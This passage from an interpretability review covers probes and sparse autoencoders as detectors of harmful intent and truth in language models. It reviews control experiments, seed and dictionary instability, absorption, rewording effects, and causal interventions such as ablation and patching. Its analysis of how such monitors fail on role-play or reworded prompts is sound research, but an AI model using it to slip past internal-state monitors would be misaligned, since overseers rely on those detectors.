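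SAE latents can also help predict the effects of fine-tuning. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which fields would be affected by fine-tuning a model on mathematics. They identified the 100 latents that changed most when they put worked maths solutions into the prompt, then measured how much worked examples from other fields changed the same latents. Fields whose examples changed these latents more tended to have larger changes in accuracy after the fine-tuning, with correlations above 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, lost 9.8 points in engineering but only 0.2 in law.

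The score predicts the size of a change but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The researchers calculated the main correlations only for fields with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The method performed poorly for reinforcement learning, mainly because the worked solutions were a poor guide to which latents would change. The study connects latents to the model's performance, but it doesn't test whether a latent that misses a concept predicts that the model will miss it too.

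### Inferring concepts from extrapolation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to identify a model's concepts without probes, by observing how it extrapolates. In one version of their test, they fine-tuned a model on a small dataset whose labels were random except that inputs in the same state got the same label. In the game Othello, for example, two sequences of moves that lead to the same board share a label. They repeated this with many random labellings and checked the model's predictions for other inputs.

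A model that represents boards should give two sequences the same label whenever they lead to the same board. If the boards differ, the labels should match only by chance. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, with 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one.

Models trained on Othello mostly predicted legal moves, but they didn't extrapolate based on the state of the board. A transformer scored 0.70 on treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained network. It scored 0.62 on distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When researchers fine-tuned models to reproduce the board, the legal moves were often right even when the board was wrong. The models seem to have learned the distinctions that matter for predicting the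 next move.

A similar test with planets gave a more extreme result. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated planetary systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They searched for a formula that described the model's predictions and found a different one for each of five sets of planetary systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

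These results show that a successful probe may reveal little about how a model generalises. In Garg's review of earlier work on a different Othello model, a linear probe identified the contents of each square with 0.99 accuracy when the categories were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". With "black", "white" and "empty", its accuracy was only 0.74, lower than that of a simple method that looked at who had placed each disc. The probe's score depended heavily on how the researchers described the board. The test by Vafa and colleagues depends only on which inputs the model treats alike, so equivalent descriptions of the board give the same result.

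Their method has its own weakness, because fine-tuning changes the model. A model may use a concept for its original task and still fail to apply it to a new task after a hundred examples. Poor extrapolation is therefore better evidence that the model can't readily reuse a concept than that it lacks the concept.

Researchers could apply the same idea to harmful intent by fine-tuning a model to answer harmful plain requests with one arbitrary word and harmless ones with another, then testing it on role-play prompts such as the request to Max the burglar. If the model consistently answered these prompts with the word for harmful requests, it would be grouping them with harmful plain requests. The training examples would have to cover many topics and include harmless requests about break-ins, or the model might learn to use that word for anything about crime.

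### Counting joint failures

To test the original prediction, researchers would have to record for every unfamiliar input whether the model failed and whether the detector failed. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 role-play requests, the model misjudges 200 and a frozen detector for harmful intent misjudges 150. If the failures were unrelated, we would expect 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 30 joint failures. Suppose there are 90:

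| | Detector fails | Detector works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Model works | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The odds ratio measures the strength of the link:

(90 × 740)/(110 × 60) ≈ 10

Here, the odds that the model fails are ten times as high when the detector fails as when it works. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link. With this many inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 15, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

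General difficulty could still explain the whole result. Suppose 200 of the requests are long and garbled, while the other 800 are clear:

| Requests | Number | Model fails | Detector fails | Joint failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 200 | 160 | 110 | 88 |
| Clear | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 90 |

Within each group the failures are unrelated (odds ratio 1), but together the groups produce the same 90 joint failures as in the first table. Researchers therefore need to compare inputs of similar difficulty, using measures such as length, perplexity or the model's error rate on other questions about the same text.

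Garg's small transformers for combining studies show that this concern is realistic. On the noisier data, where probe scores fell, the models' prediction errors were 12 to 15 times as large as on the original data. Much of this increase was unavoidable, because the error of an ideal method that knew how much the studies' true effects varied also grew roughly five- to sevenfold. That estimate is implied by Garg's comparison, in which the models' error was within 3% of the ideal method's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times as large on the noisier data. Probe scores and the models' predictions got worse together, although the models' representations had not broken down.

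As another check, researchers could train a detector for an unrelated concept, such as whether a request mentions a vehicle, and choose its threshold so that it also fails on 150 of the 1,000 inputs. If its failures had an odds ratio of 10 with the model's misjudgements of harm, the link would not be specific to harmful intent. If the ratio were 2, the much stronger link for the harm detector would be hard to attribute to difficulty alone. In the reverse comparison, the harm detector's failures should be only weakly related to the model's mistakes about vehicles.

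Wrong labels are another source of apparent joint failures. If 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and both the model and the detector judged those requests correctly, the table would include 50 joint failures that never happened. People would have to recheck the labels, especially for requests that the model and the detector both seem to get wrong.

The choice of task for the model matters just as much. The task has to require the concept, and the model's answer has to show whether the model applied it. MMLU covers too many subjects to test any single concept. Asking the model directly whether the request is harmful would be better than counting refusals, but it might answer yes every time, as the model that Villuri and colleagues studied did. Researchers should therefore also word the question in several ways and record how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

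The data from Ravulapalli and colleagues allow a rough estimate of such an odds ratio, although their probe was not tested on unfamiliar data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right on 28% of the trials that the model got wrong. Its accuracy across all the nouns in the lists was 51.5%. If that was its overall accuracy, it must have been right on about 69% of the trials that the model got right, which gives an odds ratio of about 6. The same calculation gives about 7 for Pythia-1.4B. So probe failures and model errors were clearly linked, even in a study that set out to find cases where they diverge. But some lists may have been harder than others, and these figures don't control for that.

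Testing the LessWrong idea that latents fail because they follow the model's own concepts would need both an SAE probe and a linear probe. If the idea is right, the model should do worse on prompts that only the SAE probe misses than on equally difficult prompts that both probes get right. If the SAE's dictionary is at fault, the model should do equally well on both sets. DeepMind's harmful-intent data would suit this test because the linear probe made hardly any mistakes on it, while the SAE probe made more.

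## Control experiments on probes and sparse autoencoders

A detector's score depends on the model and on choices unrelated to it, such as the random seed or the text used to train an SAE. Control experiments separate these influences by changing one of the choices while keeping the model fixed, or by applying the same method to an untrained network. Researchers can't treat a detector's success as evidence of a learned concept if it works equally well on an untrained network, or draw conclusions about the model from a failure that occurs only with certain seeds.

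### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe for parts of speech reads grammatical information from the activations or just memorises which words are nouns. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

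| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

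*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same random tag, whereas in real part-of-speech tagging a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

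Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions. Some positions had higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. On average, the real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes had learned more than the position. The same method would work for harmful intent. If a researcher shuffled the labels separately within plain and role-play requests, a probe that had learned only to recognise the format would do no better than its control.

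### Untrained networks

A control with random labels can't show whether the model learned the information in training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, using lists of nine short, numbered sentences. They added a vector to the activations of every word in one sentence, and a linear probe had to identify that sentence from the activation of a later token. Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

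When the added vector was eight times as long as a typical activation, the probes in three networks with random weights scored 31.5% immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. Without the vector, they scored 11.5% and 10.9%. Even with random weights, attention carries traces of the altered sentence to later tokens.

The researchers then froze probes trained on these networks and tested them on new text. Accuracy was 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences but 11.1% to 12.2%, about chance, when they removed the numbering from the same sentences. Removing it also shortened the text, so the cause may be the changed positions rather than the missing labels. These networks had learned no concepts, yet we might interpret the same pattern in a trained model as a concept that carries over to new sentences but not to a new format.

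The result also shows why a random-label control is not enough. On OLMo 3 32B before any training, a probe for the same task reached 37.2%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 11.3%. The probe passed the control although the model had learned nothing. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe's accuracy was 98.3%, but only the rise from 37.2% can be due to training. At that point, the model itself was still guessing when asked which sentence had been altered.

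SAEs can also produce convincing results on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to judge which tokens activated that latent. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise.

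Even a random network gives each token a consistent input vector, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. Heap and colleagues found that the latents of random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent for the word "burglar" is therefore poor evidence of anything the model has learned, and one that responds to burglary in many different wordings would be better evidence.

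### Different seeds, sizes and training texts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

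Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to describe. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of indivisible units. In an SAE for GPT-2 with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

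Latents in a larger dictionary aren't necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 components. A latent for Albert Einstein split into components for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with E. The components explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may be specific to each latent, so these results don't show that the Einstein latent is only the sum of its components.

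An SAE's training text can determine whether it finds a concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, compares an SAE trained on web text with one trained on chats. It tests whether each can rebuild the model's refusal direction, which earlier research had linked to its refusals, from a few interpretable latents. The web-text SAE could not, and its best latent for refusal was too coarse. The chat SAE did better, and its latents were also better for steering the model. Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the web-text SAE failed because of its training data, not because the model lacked the concept.

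An SAE that works poorly in a particular domain can be supplemented instead of replaced. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the original SAE and trains a second one on the original's reconstruction error in that domain. This improved reconstruction in all three domains tested, which included chemistry and Russian.

### Latents that stay silent

An SAE latent for a concept may fail to activate in some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from one of DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 responds to tokens that start with S and identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", activates instead.

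The decoder direction of latent 1085, the "short" latent, contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues say that latent 1085 has absorbed the more general feature, and their ablations indicate that the model's spelling depends on the absorbed part.

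The sparsity penalty causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so without absorption both latents would have to be active every time. A single latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty, as with the coloured shapes. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general one stayed inactive when both were present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

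Absorption could easily cause a failure on unfamiliar data. Suppose a latent for crime does not activate on "burglar" because the burglar latent already includes crime. A single-latent probe trained on requests about poison and fraud would use the crime latent and do well on those requests, but it would miss the request to Max the burglar. Adding the burglar latent would not improve the probe's fit to the training data.

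However, absorption doesn't remove anything from the reconstruction, because the specific latent supplies the missing part. So absorption alone can't explain why DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent did worse on the full reconstruction than on the original activations.

### Rewording a prompt

The active latents can also change when the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts in six ways, such as adding irrelevant context, wrapping the prompt in a different format or changing the punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, from eight language models, changes to the context or format shifted the latents more than small edits to words or punctuation did.

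Mei and Ma then trained linear probes on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts, froze them and tested them on altered prompts. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions changed. Because the probe is linear, the change in its score is an exact sum over the latents:

change in score = w₁Δz₁ + w₂Δz₂ + …

Suppose two latents have weights of 2 and −1, and a new format lowers the first latent's activation by 0.4 and raises the second's by 0.3. The score falls by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A harmful prompt that originally scored 3 stays above a threshold of zero, but one that scored 0.8 drops below it. In the experiments, the original distance from the threshold predicted repeated failures well, with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama.

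A few latents caused most of the errors. The probes used 415 and 862 latents, but resetting about 20 of them to their original values in the probe's input reversed 72% of the errors on altered prompts. These results don't show whether the rewording affected only the SAE or had already changed the model's activations in ways that matter to later layers. A linear probe on the raw activations of the same prompts would help distinguish these possibilities.

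### Running the model on reconstructions

A substitution test compares an SAE directly with the model. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model run on and measure its loss at predicting the next token. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a common score for this test:

score = (loss with average activation − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with average activation − original loss)

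A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than giving every token the same average activation. If the loss is 3 with the original activations, 3.14 with the reconstruction and 10 with the average activation, the score is (10 − 3.14)/(10 − 3) = 0.98. Some researchers use zeros instead of the average activation, which can raise an SAE's score. Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE scored 0.915 with zeros and 0.876 with the average.

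An SAE can score highly and still lose a particular concept, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose information about harmful intent helps the model predict one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.005, which lowers the score in the example by 0.0007. The score can also exceed 1. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), reconstructions scored 1.03, meaning that the model predicted text better with them than with its own activations. This may be useful, but it means the SAE has changed the model's behaviour.

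The test can also give a different result on unfamiliar text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations with methods such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests of generalisation. In some cases only the original generalised, and in others the simplified version generalised better. An SAE's reconstruction is also a simplified representation, so a detector built on it might work on new data even where the model's own computation fails.

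In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) ran substitution tests on two chat models. They tested them on text similar to the SAEs' training data and on Wikipedia articles, which they treated as out of distribution. The table shows averages across all layers.

| Model | Text | Substitution score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | familiar | 98.3% | 77.6% |
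| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia | 97.5% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | familiar | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wikipedia | 98.2% | 87.4% |

Although small in absolute terms, the drops increased the shortfall from a perfect score by about half for Llama and doubled it for Qwen. Qwen's reconstructions explained slightly more of the variance on Wikipedia but preserved the model's performance less well. Wikipedia is also a mild test, because most of the SAEs' training text came from the Pile, which includes Wikipedia. Jailbreaks or ciphers might cause much larger drops.

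### Stable subspaces

Latents that change from seed to seed may still describe something stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared different types of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
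|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that a TopK latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30% or 42%. Part of the difference is probably because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions.

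Removing the stable latents from the reconstructions raised the model's loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words. A version of GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable latents. Stability therefore distinguished trained from untrained networks, which Heap and colleagues' description scores often failed to do.

The unstable latents of different SAEs lay in much the same subspace, so the SAEs may have divided the same information in different ways. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 0). One SAE has a latent with that direction, while another has two latents, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), that sum to it. Each of the two has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the first SAE's latent, so that latent appears to be missing from the second SAE. A probe that combines the second SAE's two latents can still work where a single-latent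 probe may fail.

This is a good defence of probes that use many latents, but a weaker defence of claims about individual concepts. The shared subspace's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's full dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable latents, so saying that a concept lies somewhere in the shared subspace is not very informative.

Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since all 100 features were in the data, a latent's failure to reappear doesn't show that the concept is absent.

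An unstable latent also doesn't show that the model has the concept in the latent's description. The model is the same whichever seed the researcher chooses for the SAE, so its concepts can't depend on that seed. If such a latent misses role-play requests, we can't infer that the model's concept of harmful intent excludes fiction. A better test would repeat the experiment with SAEs that differ in seed, size and training text. If some of the resulting probes work on role-play and others don't, the failures come from the SAEs' dictionaries. If all of them fail, it becomes more plausible that the model encodes the concept differently in role-play or lacks it, although the SAEs may also share a fault.

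SAEs trained from different seeds may share faults because the sparsity penalty biases every SAE in the same way. In the coloured shapes example, every seed could produce the same latent for blue squares even if the model reads colour and shape separately. ReLU SAEs had hardly any unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, yet Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with an SAE that used the same kind of penalty. A stable latent is good evidence of a regularity in the activations, but the model may not use that regularity in its computation.

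## Interventions: does the model use what the detector reads?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction in its activations by changing the activation along that direction and observing the output. Probe scores can't show this. Suppose two numbers in an activation both track harmful intent in plain requests, but later layers use only the first to determine whether the model refuses. A probe on either number will do equally well on those requests. If the second number stops tracking harmful intent in role-play, a probe on it will fail even though the model still detects the harm. That probe will keep working if only the first number stops tracking harmful intent, but the model will no longer detect the harm.

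During training, how easily a probe can read a concept can also change differently from how much the model's predictions depend on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked twelve concepts, such as parts of speech, in two Pythia models. Probe performance usually rose throughout training, but the share of the loss's sensitivity that fell along the probes' directions often peaked early and then declined, rising again later for some concepts.

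### Removing a property

To remove a probe's direction from an activation, researchers scale w to length one and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w is 2.6 and h′ = h − 2.6w = (1.44, −1.08), which scores zero on the probe. To remove SAE latents, the researchers similarly multiply each chosen latent's strength by its direction and subtract the results from the activation. In both cases, the model then continues its computation from h′, and the researchers compare its output with the original output.

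In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which linguistic properties BERT uses by removing them. BERT is a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Because one direction rarely contains everything about a property, the researchers trained a linear probe, removed its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in its input.

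| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
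| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not hurt performance on the task, so a probe can read information that hardly matters to the task. Removing syntactic relations, the hardest property to read, did the most damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the task. However, six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship, and the number of directions removed varied enormously among them.

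The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it did in training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

### When removal has no effect

Many studies remove only the single direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this is not enough. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If later layers read the second copy, or can use it when the first is missing, the output stays the same. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use y, although removing both copies would ruin its answers.

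Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s. In one model, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the removal, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after it. On parity and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

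One training run of the tenth combination gave the opposite result. With 23 directions removed, a new probe was 51.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Its performance didn't depend on the linearly readable information at that layer, though the model may have had the same information in a nonlinear form.

Truth directions have the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tried to remove information about truth at layer 24 of a language model, but the information remained almost fully readable. The paper therefore calls the lack of an effect on the model's behaviour "uninterpretable rather than negative".

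A probe can also read a concept accurately along a direction the model barely uses. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept's strength z plus some noise, and the second is exactly 0.01z. An ordinary regression probe puts a weight of 100 on the second number, because that recovers z perfectly. If the model uses the first number, removing the probe's direction will hardly change the output. A penalty on large weights would make the probe use the first number, with slightly lower accuracy. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that in a toy transformer and Llama 2 7B, regression probes without a penalty read the concepts well, but interventions along their directions had little effect. When the penalty was chosen for its effect on interventions, intervening along the probes' directions changed the output as expected.

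### A truth probe split into latents

*Decodability is Not Causality* asks which parts of a probe's direction influence a model's behaviour. The researchers told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false. At layer 20, the general truth direction that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE at that layer in two ways:

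- by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is the latent's direction
- by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", meaning how much a tiny change in the latent's strength would alter that preference.

The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, about twenty times as many as we would expect by chance, but the other 88 on each list were different. The proportion shared was similar for the top 50 and the top 200.

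Next, the researchers removed latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such latents flipped 27%. Removing sets of the same size flipped about 6% if the latents ranked highly only for the probe, and 1% if they were random. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't stopped it from following the format.

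This comparison favours the shared latents because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the output and excluded the most influential latents from the probe-only set. The gap was smaller (12.2% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones) when they chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

A further comparison, using the latents that contribute most to the probe's score, gives a different picture of the probe. A latent's contribution is its alignment multiplied by how strongly it is active. A latent with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 20 contributes 2, whereas one with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 1 contributes only 0.5. All sets in the table contain 16 latents.

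| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The latents in the first row flipped the most answers, although the researchers chose them without considering the model's output. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe read something that affects the model's answers. Alignment alone poorly predicted which latents were responsible, but alignment combined with activation strength predicted this well.

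It is less clear that these latents represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Much of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times. But the removal still changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" answers (4%). Latents that simply promote the word "True" could cause such a shift.

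The change in accuracy suggests that removing the latents did more than push all the "True" answers equally towards "False". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, or by 58 statements, so about 74 of the 90 flips must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Most of the original "True" answers were wrong, so an equal push should have corrected more answers than it spoiled. The latents therefore seem to support "True" mainly when the statement is true. Alternatively, the model may have been less certain of its "True" answers on true statements because it had been told to lie, so a general push was enough to flip them.

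The experiment covered one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. An SAE trained with another seed might divide the truth direction among different latents.

### Do causal features predict behaviour on new data?

A detector might be more reliable on unfamiliar data if it reads features that the model actually uses rather than accidental correlates. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by predicting whether Llama 3 8B's answers were right.

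They identified causal features by patching, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part of another. For a single direction v of length one, patching from an activation g into an activation h gives

h′ = h + ((g − h)·v)v

In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Suppose the bounds are $2 and $5, and the model answers "yes" for a $3 item and "no" for a $7 item. If copying the activations along a few directions from the second prompt into the first changes the answer to "no", those directions control the model's decision. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions for which such swaps most often have the intended effect.

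They then used these directions to judge answers to new prompts, such as ones with prices in lira instead of dollars. In counterfactual simulation, they copied the directions from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer to those prompts as to the new one, it had probably reached that answer in its usual way, and the researchers counted that answer as more likely to be right.

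The test included four other tasks, one of them MMLU. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads, for example, that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave someone a bottle of milk, and has to name Mary as the recipient. RAVEL tests factual knowledge, and UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction. The table shows AUROCs for seven of the ten shifts. Both probes are linear, and "Confidence" is the best of four scores based on the probabilities the model gave its own output.

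| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal feature | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, other currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| IOI, other language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, other language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, other worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
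| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. The last-token probe did well on familiar prompts (AUROC 0.96 for prices and 0.94 for UnlearnHP) but much worse on most of the new ones.

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe both in the features it uses and in running the model many times. Comparing the two probes isolates the effect of the choice of feature. On the six shifts for prices, IOI and RAVEL, the probe on the causal feature did better by 0.02 to 0.22. On MMLU and UnlearnHP the two were practically equal, probably because the causal features were at the last token anyway. On reworded IOI sentences, however, a probe on parts of the activation outside the causal feature did better, reaching 0.75 compared with 0.67 for the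 probe on the causal feature.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, repeated the test on code. Two models wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct, and the researchers predicted which verdicts to trust. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, an ordinary probe and a probe on a six-dimensional causal subspace both had an AUROC of 0.76. When the programming language changed, the ordinary probe fell to 0.67 and the subspace probe only to 0.73. Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces reached 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of dimensions can't explain the advantage.

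The causal methods had no significant advantage for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers trained the predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical coding tasks, even Qwen's causal probe did no better than guessing (0.49). At some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on that subspace was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the verdict was right. A model can represent "this program is correct" just as clearly when it is mistaken, so a feature can control the verdict without being a good predictor of whether the verdict is right.

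Features can also predict behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many models trained on the same tasks, including turning English statements into questions. Some models learned a rule based on sentence structure that worked on new sentences. Certain attention patterns predicted which models learned this rule, even where interventions suggested those patterns worked against it.

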